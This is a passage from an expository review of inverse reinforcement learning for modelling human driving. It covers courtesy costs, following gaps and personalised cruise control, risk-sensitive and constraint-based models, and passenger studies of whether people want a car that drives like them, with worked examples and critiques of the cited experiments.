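When Huang and colleagues removed the feature for braking forced on others, the test error rose by 6% for the personal rewards and by 27% for the shared one (last row of the table). Some driving behaviour is apparently easier to predict if we assume that drivers care about the people around them, or at least behave as if they do. A program without such a feature has to attribute the same behaviour to something else, most obviously caution.

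In an invented example, a driver wants to move left, and a faster car is approaching from behind in that lane. If she goes now, she will be 10 metres in front of it and it will have to brake at 1.2 m/s². If she waits three seconds, it will have passed, and the next car will be 50 metres behind her. Each second of delay takes half a point off her score, so waiting lowers it by 1.5 points.

Suppose she is cautious and subtracts 30 points divided by the distance to the car behind. That is 3 points for going and 0.6 for waiting. Or suppose she is courteous and subtracts 2 points for each m/s² of braking she causes, which is 2.4 points for going and none for waiting. In both cases, waiting scores 0.9 points higher than going, and she waits about 71% of the time. An observer whose model has only a caution feature will fit her behaviour perfectly and call her cautious, even if she is courteous.

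To distinguish caution from courtesy, the observer could look for a case where a car is close behind the driver but slower than she is. Suppose it is 10 metres back and 5 m/s slower, so it won't have to brake and will be 25 metres back after three seconds. The cautious driver waits 57% of the time in this case, and the courteous one 18%. Her waiting here would therefore favour caution by about 3 to 1.

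In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) define courtesy more generally. They assume that the other driver has a cost function too, and they measure how much a manoeuvre raises that driver's cost above what it would otherwise have been:

$$\text{courtesy cost} = \max(0,\ \text{other driver's cost} - \text{other driver's cost in the alternative})$$

Even a feature that sounds like a plain measurement can include a judgement about what drivers owe one another, because someone has to choose the alternative to compare the car's behaviour with. Sun and colleagues consider three alternatives: the car isn't there, it does everything it can to help, or it carries on as before. In one of their simulations, a person wants to turn right into the path of an oncoming car. Compared with the car not being there, carrying on is discourteous because it makes the person wait, and under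 this definition the simulated car gave way. But it went first when the alternative was carrying on as before, since doing so then counted as no extra harm to the person.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether real drivers are courteous, using 153 left lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 in California. They fitted a cost function to 100 of the lane changes, once without the courtesy term and once with it. They set the weight on getting into the target lane to 1 to fix the scale.

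| Feature | Weight without courtesy | Weight with courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the target lane | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Departure from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | not included | 98,900 |

The model fitted the training data better with the courtesy term, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that any extra feature would allow a better fit. The 53 lane changes held out for testing are better evidence. On these, the paths planned with courtesy were closer on average to the real ones than those planned without it, and they left more room for the driver behind.

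Adding the courtesy term raised the weight on closeness by half, whereas it should have fallen if what looked like caution had been courtesy. The weight on keeping to the speed limit fell to about a hundredth of its former value, while the weight on jerk rose more than a hundredfold. These drivers seem eager to keep their speed up when the courtesy term is left out, but they seem to want a smooth ride when it is included. Perhaps a driver who merges at a good speed also spares the car behind from braking, so consideration looked like a love of speed in the first fit.

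Another possibility is that 100 lane changes weren't enough to determine the weights. Sun and colleagues assumed that each driver had chosen the best trajectory of all those close to it, and estimated the sum over alternatives from how quickly the cost rises around that trajectory, rather than by sampling candidates. When Wu and colleagues tried this method on their roundabout data, its predicted paths were nearly as accurate as those from sampling, with an average error of 0.23 metres against 0.21. But they found that training was sensitive to noise and to the choice of features. The hundredfold changes in weights after one feature was added are a reason to trust the predicted paths more than the individual weights.

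Drivers also have a selfish reason to avoid making someone brake, since that person might not brake in time. Huang and colleagues include a separate feature for the risk from behind, which should account for some of this motive. But a car close behind usually also has to slow down, so a minute of one person's driving may not be enough to separate concern for oneself from concern for others.

### The same features in another situation

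Wu and colleagues provide some evidence on whether weights carry over between situations. They used INTERACTION, a later collection of recordings of roundabouts, junctions and merges in several countries. They fitted one reward to cars crossing a roundabout without interference and another to cars merging into a roundabout in front of or behind another driver. The table gives the size of each weight relative to the weight on forward acceleration.

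| Feature | Driving alone | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | 1 | 1 |
| Forward jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Departure from the speed limit | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Sideways acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Closeness to the other car | not included | 0.007 |
| Reaching the crossing point together | not included | 0.022 |

The weights on forward acceleration and speed keep roughly the same proportions, but the weight on jerk is about 50 times smaller in the merging case. Wu and colleagues conclude that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they are interacting with someone. That is plausible because a driver who sees a gap may have to take it abruptly. However, the two sets of recordings came from different roundabouts and presumably from different drivers. Wu and colleagues also divided each feature by its largest value in the data. If the most abrupt merge was much more abrupt than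 anything in the other set, the weights wouldn't be on the same scale.

The low weights on closeness measure only how much drivers wanted extra room when all the options were reasonably safe, because the program that generated the candidates had already thrown out every path that led to a collision. They don't show that drivers were indifferent to a crash. Drivers may also mind sideways acceleration despite its tiny weight. On a fixed curve, sideways acceleration rises and falls with speed, and Wu and colleagues used a penalty that tends to keep one of two overlapping features and shrink the other towards zero.

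When Wu and colleagues applied the merging reward to places with a different road layout, its average prediction error rose only from 0.066 to 0.072 metres. The error for the reward for driving alone rose more, from 0.21 to 0.74 metres. A neural network that learned its own features went from 3.7 to 47 metres, though it was trained on very few drives. Hand-picked features seem to help a reward work on new roads, even when its individual weights are hard to interpret.

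### Several kinds of driver in one recording

Wu and colleagues describe their reward as essentially an average over everyone in the data. Such an average may not describe any individual driver. Suppose that half the drivers passing a parked van are like the patient driver, who waits 73% of the time, and half are like the hurried one, who waits 27% of the time. Overall they wait half the time. If the program keeps the weight on closeness at −4, it will fit that overall rate by giving each second of delay a weight of −1, midway between the patient driver's −0.5 and the hurried driver's −1.5. It then predicts that every driver is equally likely to wait or go, which is wrong for all of them.

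If the observer sees each driver at only one van like this, the average driver and the mixture of two types predict the same data. The observer can distinguish them only by seeing the same driver several times. Under the mixture, a randomly chosen driver waits at three vans in a row about 21% of the time, against 12.5% for the average driver. A recording that follows 3,000 people for a minute each is therefore less informative about personal style than its size suggests.

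*Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), tries to recover the variety in human driving. They took 270 drives through two roundabouts from the INTERACTION data, choosing cars that interacted little with other traffic, and kept 60 for testing. They used three features: squared acceleration, squared jerk and squared departure from a desired speed. For every driver, the desired speed was the one that would produce a sideways acceleration of 1.8 m/s², which is 6 m/s on a bend with a radius of 20 metres.

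They compared a single reward with two ways of using several. The first sorted drives with similar features into three groups and fitted a reward to each group. The second fitted a reward to each drive and, for a new driver, averaged the rewards of the drives that looked most similar. The average prediction error was 9.91 metres with a single reward, 8.67 with three groups, and 6.46 with the averaged rewards of the 19 most similar drives.

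On real recordings, averaging the rewards of the 19 most similar drives worked best. On artificial data without measurement noise, copying the reward of the single most similar drive was best, and averaging over more made the predictions worse. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to noise and sparse data in the real recordings. One trip round a roundabout evidently isn't enough to infer its driver's reward reliably, though it can show which other drives it resembles.

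Ten students who knew about self-driving technology also judged the styles. Each watched 60 videos of drives that the program had generated from its three rewards, and decided whether the driver was trying to hold a desired speed, was trying to minimise acceleration, or had no clear preference. Their answers largely agreed with the program's weights. In a second test, the students compared generated drives with a real one, and chose drives from the new methods as the better imitation more often than drives from a single reward.

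In the first test, people recognised the driving styles that the rewards produced. But the students were judging the program's driving, so they could not confirm that the people in the recordings had those preferences. The students might also have made the same mistakes as the program. The method assumes that drives with similar features come from drivers with similar rewards, so it would group anyone who went slowly round the bend because they thought it was icy with people who like a gentle ride.

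More recent work again gives each driver a separate weight. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) fits a model of cars negotiating a junction without traffic lights, and each car's weight is on safety. Faster cars mostly got smaller weights and slower cars larger ones, which the study interprets as aggressive and conservative driving. This is a natural interpretation, but a driver who is slow because someone is in the way could also get a large weight. The model also has shared weights for the different parts of the cost, which all started at 1 and stayed close to it. The study attributes this to having put the parts on similar scales beforehand, but the weights would also stay near 1 if the data had little influence on them.

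In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koev (2026) considers recordings of drivers who vary in how well they treat other people. If considerate and pushy drivers are equally common, a program that fits a single reward may settle on either style arbitrarily or switch between them during training. If most drivers are safe and a few are hostile, the fitted reward partly reflects the hostility, and a car trained on the recording crashes more often than one trained on safe drivers alone. Other methods try to sort the drivers into types and fit a reward to each, but Koev notes that this takes much more computation.

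Koev's alternative lets a designer choose the balance between the car's own progress and its effect on its neighbours. The program learns the mechanics of driving from everybody, and an added term steers its reward towards the chosen balance. This makes sense for building a car, and Sun and colleagues had already suggested in their courtesy study that a designer might want a car to be more considerate than people are. But the balance in the finished reward then comes partly from the designer, so it isn't evidence of what the recorded drivers wanted. Koev found that the added term could steer the learned behaviour towards the chosen balance in two small grid worlds and a simulated junction. Those tests used artificial drivers whose styles Koev had set, whereas nobody knows how many of the commuters on Highway 101 were considerate.

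## The distance kept from the car in front

The gap to the car in front is easy to measure, but how cautious it makes a driver look depends on whether the observer measures it in metres or in seconds.

Suppose a driver stays 30 metres behind the car in front in town, where she drives at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and 60 metres behind on the highway, where she drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Her time headway is 2 seconds in both places. Judged by distance, she looks twice as cautious on the highway, though she may be following a single habit.

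An IRL program that uses distance alone would exaggerate the difference. Suppose its cost function adds 1 point for each metre of gap, because a driver who hangs back lets other cars cut in, and a penalty for closeness equal to a weight divided by the gap. The total is lowest when the gap is the square root of the weight. Thirty metres in town implies a weight of 900 and 60 metres on the highway implies 3,600, so she seems to mind closeness four times as much on the highway. If the program has equal amounts of both kinds of driving and must use one weight, it matches her average closeness (1 divided by the gap) with a weight of 1,600 and plans a gap of 40 metres everywhere. That is 2.7 seconds in town, which would probably annoy her, and 1.3 seconds on the highway, which might frighten her.

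Comparing people by distance alone can mislead in the same way. A man who stays 45 metres back on the highway would look more careful than she does in town, though his headway is only 1.5 seconds.

Instead of a constant headway, another driver might sensibly want enough room to stop even if the car in front stops dead. If she takes one second to react and brakes at 7.5 m/s², she needs 30 metres at 15 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s, which is a headway of 2 seconds in town and 3 on the highway. An observer who saw these two drivers only in town couldn't tell them apart, so it helps to know a driver's gap at many speeds.

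### A cruise control that learns the gap

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap from the car in front. It usually offers a few gap settings, such as long, medium and short. *Personalized Car Following for Autonomous Driving with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces these settings with a curve of the gap each driver prefers at each speed.

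They describe each moment by the car's speed, from 0 to 36 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s, and its gap, from 0 to 120 metres in steps of 0.5 metres, which gives about 17,600 combinations. The reward is a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions spread over this grid, so it can take almost any smooth shape. The program finds the weights with the maximum-entropy loop. Then, for each speed, it picks the gap with the highest reward, and an ordinary controller keeps the car at that gap. *Studies on Drivers' Driving Styles Based on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2018) had earlier fitted a similar reward to recordings from a test vehicle.

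Zhao and colleagues recorded a Lexus prototype on ordinary roads in Michigan and California, and compared their learned curve with a simpler model, the intelligent driver model, on three test drives. The typical error in the gap was 17%, 52% and 34% with the learned curve, against 27%, 71% and 39% with the simpler model. The learned curve was more accurate on all three drives, although an error of 52% is still large. The simpler model used a fixed headway of 1.5 seconds, apparently a standard value that was not fitted to the driver. Fitting it might have closed much of the difference.

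Other researchers measure the headway directly and build it into a feature. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, set the preferred gap in steady traffic at 5 metres plus the car's speed times the average headway in the recording. *Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control and Impacts on Mixed Traffic* (2021) uses the minimum headway instead. Suppose a driver's headway averages 2 seconds, with a minimum of 1 second. At 30 m/s, with the same 5 metres added, her preferred gap would be 65 metres using the average and 35 metres using the minimum. In both cases, the weight that IRL learns shows only how strictly she keeps to the gap the researchers calculated.

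Describing a driver by a single preferred gap may also be too simple. Ozkan and colleagues had one person drive nine simulated scenarios 30 times each, and the driving varied a good deal between runs of the same scenario. They therefore fitted weights to every three-second stretch and kept the whole distribution of weights.

A personalized cruise control has to learn a new customer's style from far fewer than 270 drives. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, tried to do this with ten or fewer stretches of following, each at least 30 seconds long. They used recordings of 49 drivers on real roads around Ann Arbor, Michigan. For 42 of the drivers, they divided speed and gap into five bands each, learned a weight for each of the 25 combinations, and sorted the drivers into four styles. They then matched each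 of the other seven drivers to a style from a few stretches, and checked the match against the result of IRL on the rest of that driver's data. The best accuracy was 85.7% (six of the seven drivers), but it was below 60% with fewer than six stretches.

The bands are wide, though. One driver's favourite combination was a speed of 28 to 33 m/s and a gap of 24 to 48 metres, which gives headways from 0.7 to 1.7 seconds and so includes both tailgating and fairly ordinary following. Drivers of one style preferred low speeds and short gaps. Sheng and colleagues note that this is usual in heavy traffic, so the style may partly reflect the roads those people drove on.

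### How often drivers took over

A driver who dislikes the gap her cruise control keeps can override it by pressing a pedal. In a simulator test with four drivers, the 2022 system reduced these overrides by up to 93.4% compared with cruise control based on the intelligent driver model. Three of the drivers had supplied the training data. The fourth provided a short driving sample, and the program chose the existing model that gave that sample the highest reward.

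Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control*, then used the overrides as evidence. Pressing the accelerator suggests that the driver wants a shorter gap, and pressing the brake suggests a longer one. The program ignores very brief presses. Drivers often let go of the pedal before or after reaching the gap they want, so the program estimates that gap and adjusts the curve around the current speed.

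Five people drove in a simulator, with four five-minute profiles of the leading car's speed for the manual driving. Then they tried four kinds of cruise control, in traffic they had met before and in new traffic. The averages were:

| Cruise control | Time with a foot on a pedal | Overrides per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed headway that the driver chose | 20.3% | 10.7 |
| Fixed headway, adjusted after overrides | 8.2% | 6.3 |
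| IRL curve | 14.5% | 6.4 |
| IRL curve, adjusted after overrides | 7.5% | 4.1 |

The full system cut the time drivers spent overriding by nearly two thirds. But most of that improvement came from adjusting in response to overrides, and a fixed headway with the same adjustments did almost as well. In new traffic, drivers overrode the adjusted fixed headway 8.0% of the time and the adjusted IRL curve 9.0% of the time, though they overrode the IRL curve on fewer separate occasions. The unadjusted IRL curve did worse than the fixed headway in three of the ten combinations of driver and traffic.

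The fixed headways were also a weak baseline, because they were limited to 1, 3 and 4 seconds. A driver who likes 2 seconds would have had to override all of them, and an ordinary 2-second setting might have satisfied her without any learning.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gaussian Process Regression-based Real-time Framework*, the same group used a statistical method that fits a smooth curve through scattered overrides. It cut interventions by up to 70.9%, again in a simulator. Zhao and colleagues left tests in real cars for future work. Such tests matter because a short gap is more frightening when a collision would hurt. More recently, *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined takeovers in everyday driving, and *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (2026) applied learning from overrides to personalised overtaking.

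### A gap as an attitude to risk

One possible reason for a large gap is that the driver weighs uncertain dangers more heavily than other people do.

Suppose the car in front has a 30% chance of braking hard in the next few seconds. Following closely carries a penalty of 10 points if it brakes and none if it doesn't, while hanging back carries a penalty of 4 points either way. A risk-neutral driver, who minimizes the average penalty, follows closely because 3 is less than 4. A second driver has the same penalties but prepares for the highest chance of braking she considers plausible, which is 85%. For her, following closely counts as 8.5 points, so she hangs back. A program that treated the second driver as risk-neutral would have to raise the penalty for being caught too close from 10 points to more than 13 to explain her gap.

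Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, built this difference into IRL, extending earlier work led by Anirudha Majumdar, one of the group. They assume that a driver judges an uncertain cost Z by

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in Q} \sum_i q_i Z_i$$

Here i indexes the other car's possible actions, q assigns a probability to each action, and Q contains every q that the driver takes seriously. She is risk-neutral if Q contains only the true probabilities, and always plans for the worst case if Q contains every possible q. The program learns Q and the feature weights together, using the noisy-choice model.

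Ten people played a driving game in a commercial simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, that car carried on, sped up, slowed down (30% probability each) or changed lanes (10%). Each person had a minute to practise, a minute of driving for the program to learn from, and a minute for testing its predictions.

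The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance with less error than a risk-neutral model for all ten people. The reduction ranged from 2.6% to 22.0% and averaged 10.6%. It was largest for a participant who stayed about six car lengths back. The program inferred that this person treated the chance of the other car slowing down as between 50% and 85%, when the actual chance was 30%. For a participant who stayed about three car lengths back, the two models did about equally well.

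These gains are meaningful because they were measured on a minute of driving that the program hadn't been given, where a model that was merely more flexible could easily have done worse. For the cautious participant, the risk-sensitive model's largest errors came when the cars were far apart. In one episode when they were close, it assigned about 89% probability to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model assigned most of its probability to the gap shrinking further.

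Singh and colleagues argue that changing the weights can't have the same effect, since both models gave this participant very similar weights. The weights are mostly similar, although the one on being too close nearly doubled, from 0.047 to 0.092. All participants also had the same instruction to stay close, which makes it less likely that this one left a large gap simply because they preferred open road.

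But the game doesn't separate an attitude to risk from a mistaken belief, which was also the problem with the driver who feared ice. Nobody told the participants the probabilities, so the same set Q could describe someone who prepared for the worst or someone who thought the other car usually slowed down. Telling participants the probabilities would help separate the two.

A related experiment had a computer follow a car that occasionally made an emergency stop. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that a program trained to do well in its worst runs kept a safer distance and used the accelerator and brake less. Aversion to risk can therefore produce both a large clearance and a smoother ride, as the wider line through the bend can.

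### A gap as a limit

Another driver may keep her distance because she follows a rule, such as never following by less than 2 seconds, and not because she has a particular liking for distance or an unusual fear of a crash. *Inverse constraint learning* infers such rules by taking the driver's reward as known and finding the limit that would explain why she didn't get more reward.

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, use a loop:

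1. Find the best way to drive under the known reward and the current limit.
2. Compare the result with the human driving. Raise the penalty on combinations of speed and gap that the program uses and people avoid, while keeping the people's own average penalty below a threshold.
3. Repeat until the program drives much as the people do.

The threshold applies to the average over all drives, so a single drive can exceed it. Gaurav and colleagues call this a soft constraint. It works better with noisy recordings than a strict rule would, but it isn't quite the same as a limit the driver never crosses.

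The program learned a limit on the distance to the car in front from about 100 human drives in highD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German highways. The known reward was for reaching the end of the road without a collision. The learned limit was about 60 to 80 metres at 20 m/s and about 125 to 150 metres at 40 m/s. Both are roughly 3 to 4 seconds, although the distances are measured between the centres of the cars, so the actual space was a few metres less. The program had only speed and distance as inputs, so this result gives some support for measuring gaps in seconds.

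The result is much weaker evidence that these drivers had a limit. Some of the human driving fell inside the region the program had marked as forbidden. More importantly, the assumed reward gave drivers no reason to want extra distance for its own sake, so the program had to attribute any extra distance to a limit. Gaurav and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both, and that for simplicity they assume the reward is known.

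*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a test on highD traffic in which the limit to be inferred is already known. The researchers set a minimum distance of 20 metres, trained a program to respect it, and used that program's driving as the demonstrations. They then used four methods to infer the limit, and the cars trained on the results broke it in 19% to 41% of runs. The method that led to the fewest violations also produced poor driving.

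Twenty metres takes only 0.67 seconds to cover at 30 m/s, the average speed in highD. The researchers had considered 60 metres, the recommended 2 seconds at that speed, but even a program given this limit often drove off the road to keep its distance. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the chosen limits arbitrary and notes that even the expert program couldn't obey them fully. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fewer violations and higher rewards on the same tasks. These results show progress in recovering a rule that someone has written down, but they don't show whether German drivers follow one.

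### A wet road, a nervous leader and an urgent trip

The three explanations predict different behaviour when conditions change. Suppose three drivers all keep a headway of 2 seconds, and each loses 1 point per second of headway because other cars cut in.

- One likes distance. She also loses the square of the difference between her headway and 2.5 seconds.
- One worries about risk. She also loses 4 points divided by her headway, where the 4 reflects how likely and how bad she thinks a collision would be.
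- One has a limit. She loses nothing else but refuses to go below 2 seconds.

A driver on an urgent trip might mind each second of headway twice as much. Halving a 2-second gap gets her there only one second sooner, but she may want to stop anyone from cutting in. On a wet road, or behind a nervous driver who keeps braking, the danger might double instead. The table gives the headway that each driver would then choose.

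| Situation | Likes distance | Worries about risk | Has a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Urgent trip | 1.5 s | 1.4 s | 2.0 s |
| Wet road or nervous leader | 2.0 s | 2.8 s | 2.0 s |

Observing the drivers on an urgent trip would identify the one with a limit but would hardly distinguish the other two. Observing them on a wet road or behind a nervous driver would identify the one who worries about risk. At 30 m/s in the rain, she would want a gap of about 85 metres, but a cruise control that had learned her gap on dry roads would still keep 60 metres.

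A limit can also depend on the road. If a driver's rule is always to leave enough room to stop, she will drop back in the rain too. Observing her behind a car that brakes often is a better test than rain, because her rule already allows for the car in front stopping dead and so doesn't depend on how often it brakes.

None of these experiments varied both danger and urgency for the same driver. The 2022 cruise control comes closest on weather, because Zhao and colleagues sorted recordings by rain, snow, cloud, visibility and time of day, and trained separate models for different conditions. A car can therefore leave more room in fog if people do, but only if it has recordings of people driving in fog. The highD recordings can't show which drivers were in a hurry. *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors* (Wen, Jian and He, 2023) uses IRL to study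 a different change, in which the car in front is automated instead of driven by a person, but people may react to an automated car for reasons other than how it brakes.

An adapted version of Singh and colleagues' game could separate the three explanations. Each participant would be told the probabilities and would follow both a car driven calmly and one driven nervously. On some runs, participants would earn a bonus for staying close.

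## Passengers who wanted a more cautious car than they drove

A cruise control that learns a driver's usual gap and then keeps it is based on the assumption that she wants as a passenger what she chose as a driver. Kuderer and colleagues made the same assumption when they hoped that an owner could teach a car her style in a few minutes on the highway. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* by driving people around in each person's own style without telling them it was theirs.

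Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route with 14 traffic situations, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a classroom projection screen. In a later session, they rode as passengers in the same simulator through six of those situations, which the researchers had combined into four tasks. Each student experienced every task in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They then rated each style for comfort, safety, how much they would want it for everyday use, and how closely it resembled their own driving.

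In a pilot, people had recognised their own driving from the simulator's quirks, such as a stiff brake that made them stop too early. To disguise it, Basu and colleagues adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and the other cars, shuffled the order of the tasks and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble on the expressway.

### A score for caution

To compare the styles, Basu and colleagues computed a *defensiveness score*. They scaled each feature so that different units were comparable, reversed the sign of the speeds so that a higher number always meant more caution, and averaged the features for each task. Suppose that on the right turn participants enter the junction at 6 m/s on average and reach 7 m/s in the turn, both with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. A driver who enters at 8 m/s and stays at that speed in the turn gets −1 and −0.5, so her score for the task is −0.75.

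| Task | Features in the score | Aggressive car | Defensive car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change lanes when the car in front slows, then move back | Distance and time headway to the car in front, while following and while changing lanes; distance to the car behind on moving back | −0.77 | −0.22 |
| 2. Change lanes with a fast car approaching, then move back into steady traffic | The same, without the distance to the car behind | −0.89 | 1.33 |
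| 3. Stop at a light, then turn left | Distance and time allowed for braking; speed before the junction, at it and in the turn | −1.82 | 0.77 |
| 4. Turn right on green | Speed at the junction and in the turn | −1.49 | 0.72 |

The score covers speed and clearance but not acceleration or jerk, so a car that brakes early and roughly would count as defensive. It also doesn't account for how much each feature matters to the person, which IRL would try to infer.

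Thirteen of the 15 students scored between the aggressive car and the defensive car overall. The first task was unusual because the defensive car wasn't especially defensive on it. The researchers had made both reference cars by driving them, and their defensive car left less room than the aggressive car when it moved back into the right lane.

### What the passengers chose

Overall, the styles that people rated highest for everyday use were more defensive than their own driving (t = −2.58, p = .012). When the tasks were analyzed separately, the difference was significant only for tasks 2 and 3. Nine of the 15 people preferred a style other than their own on at least one task.

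On the first task, participants on average chose a *more* aggressive style than their own. Several had left more room than the defensive car did but still preferred the defensive car. One passenger, riding through a recording of their own driving, complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% of people failed to pick out their own driving style. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of only .40 with that of their real style, but .86 with that of the style they preferred. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they *think* they drive.

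The ratings would look much the same if students thought a ride resembled their own driving because they had enjoyed it. Most people think they drive well, so a student may well say that a ride she liked was similar to her own driving, especially as the students rated preference and similarity in the same short interview just after the rides. The misidentification figures are also less bad than they sound, since a person guessing among four styles would be wrong 75% of the time.

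### How far fifteen students can take us

The test behind the main result used about 60 pairs of scores, roughly four from each student, and treated them as separate observations. But four answers from one student give less information than four answers from four students. In the extreme case, where each student's answers all showed the same difference, the study would have had only 15 observations, and t would have been about −1.3 (p ≈ .22). By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.15 among each student's answers would be enough to raise p above .05. Preferences varied a good deal from task to task, which suggests that the correlation wasn't large, but the evidence is still weaker than p = .012 implies.

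The choice of styles matters too. Averaged over the four tasks, the aggressive car scored −1.24 and the defensive car +0.65, while a typical participant would be near zero. So the aggressive car was about twice as far from ordinary driving as the defensive one. Passengers who disliked the aggressive car and picked at random among the other three styles would, on average, choose a style about 0.2 points more defensive than their own driving, even though they had only shown that they didn't want to ride in a very aggressive car. A car slightly more aggressive than each participant's own driving would have been a fairer alternative.

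The simulator also didn't move, which may have affected how the students drove. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, note that people who can't feel the car's motion tend to drive too fast and accelerate too hard. If that happened here, the recordings were more aggressive than the students' everyday driving. A student who preferred the defensive car and thought its style was her own may have been right about how she drives on a real road. This would explain both main findings without any difference between drivers and passengers.

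The sample was also young. Twelve of the 15 were between 18 and 24, and only one described himself as a conservative driver.

Some of these students evidently did want a car that drove like them. Nine preferred another style at least once, which leaves six who apparently preferred their own on all four tasks. Ties complicate the count, but someone choosing at random would do that about once in 256 attempts.

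### A correct objective and the wrong ride

If the finding does hold, it poses a different problem for IRL than the ambiguities discussed so far, because the problem would remain even if a program recovered the driver's objective perfectly.

The driver on the 20-metre bend loses one point for each second and one for each unit of squared lateral acceleration. If she can choose any speed, her best is 5.0 m/s, or 18 km/h. Suppose that as a passenger she minds the sideways push four times as much, so her best speed is 3.8 m/s, or about 14 km/h. A car that has learned her driving objective exactly will still take the bend at 5.0 m/s, and she will lose 2.2 more points than she would at 3.8 m/s. Watching her drive round a thousand more bends would only make the program's estimate of 5.0 m/s more certain.

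Basu and colleagues found that the gap between drivers' own style and the style they preferred in a car depended on the task. On the first task, drivers preferred a less cautious style than their own. Making the car more cautious than its owner by a fixed amount would therefore not work for every task, though it would be simple to do in a system like *STAGE* (2026). *STAGE* generates personalised driving and controls the car's style with a single number, where zero is regular driving and negative values are more conservative, so a carmaker could learn the owner's number and subtract a little. Basu and colleagues conclude that a car needs other kinds of guidance from its owner as well as demonstrations.

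A survey at Florida Atlantic University suggests that the gap also differs between people. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian (2021) asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive. They scored each answer 0 for cautious, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for aggressive. Driving more than 5 mph over the limit on the highway, for example, scored 1. The average was 0.482 for the respondents' own driving and 0.381 for the car. Each score covered six questions, so the difference is equivalent to each person making about one answer one step more cautious for the car.

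Craig and Nojoumian think that people want a milder version of their own style, so that more aggressive drivers want a more aggressive car. Their figures for men and women fit this only loosely. Men and women scored nearly the same for their own driving (0.497 and 0.470), but men expected a car at 0.439 and women one at 0.336. The small difference in how they said they drove can't explain most of the difference in what they wanted from the car.

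The survey also complicates Basu and colleagues' conclusion. Its respondents described their own driving, so the first score measures how they think they drive. If people simply wanted that style, the two scores should have matched, but respondents asked for something gentler. Most of them were probably imagining what a ride in a driverless car would be like, though. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that even in February 2026, more than nine in ten US adults had never ridden in one.

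### The case for a car like its owner

Many researchers still expect people to be happiest with their own driving style. A familiar style is easier to predict, and people often object when someone else drives differently. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, say that studies converge on a benefit from mimicking the driver's style, though they suspect that the benefit varies with trust and road conditions. Haselberger and colleagues, reviewing much the same field, call the findings inconclusive.

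Some good evidence for similarity comes from a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. In *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022) had 24 people ride along a simulated English road in three driving styles. Two were recordings of other people's driving, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a machine-learning program. The passengers found the defensive recording the most comfortable. They also rated how natural each style was, which the instructions defined as how close it was to their own driving. People who scored high on sensation seeking rated the aggressive recording as more natural.

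The participants had also driven the route themselves. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same experiment, compared each automated ride with the passenger's own driving on each stretch of road. Passengers found rides more comfortable when they were closer to their own driving in speed, forward jerk, lane position and rate of turning.

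This supports learning from demonstrations, but passengers could still want a bit more caution than they drive with. Suppose a woman drives a road at 80 km/h and would like to be driven at 75. She tries cars that go at 60, 78 and 100. She will like the one at 78 best because it is closest to 75. It is also the closest to her own speed, so similarity to her own driving predicts her comfort even though she wants to go slower. She would have to try 75 and 80 to show which she prefers.

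Some passengers, though, want a car that drives less cautiously than they do. Peng, Merat and colleagues describe an earlier study in which drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster style of the younger group. Perhaps the older drivers had been going slowly to allow for their own reactions, and saw no need for a machine to do the same.

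Evidence for matching a car's personality to its passenger's is also mixed. Newman's *What humans want, in an automated vehicle* reports a University of Michigan study in which more than 440 drivers watched videos from the front seat of an automated car and rated its apparent personality. People who were not especially agreeable or conscientious themselves still felt safer if the car seemed to be.

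### Later replays and adjustable cars

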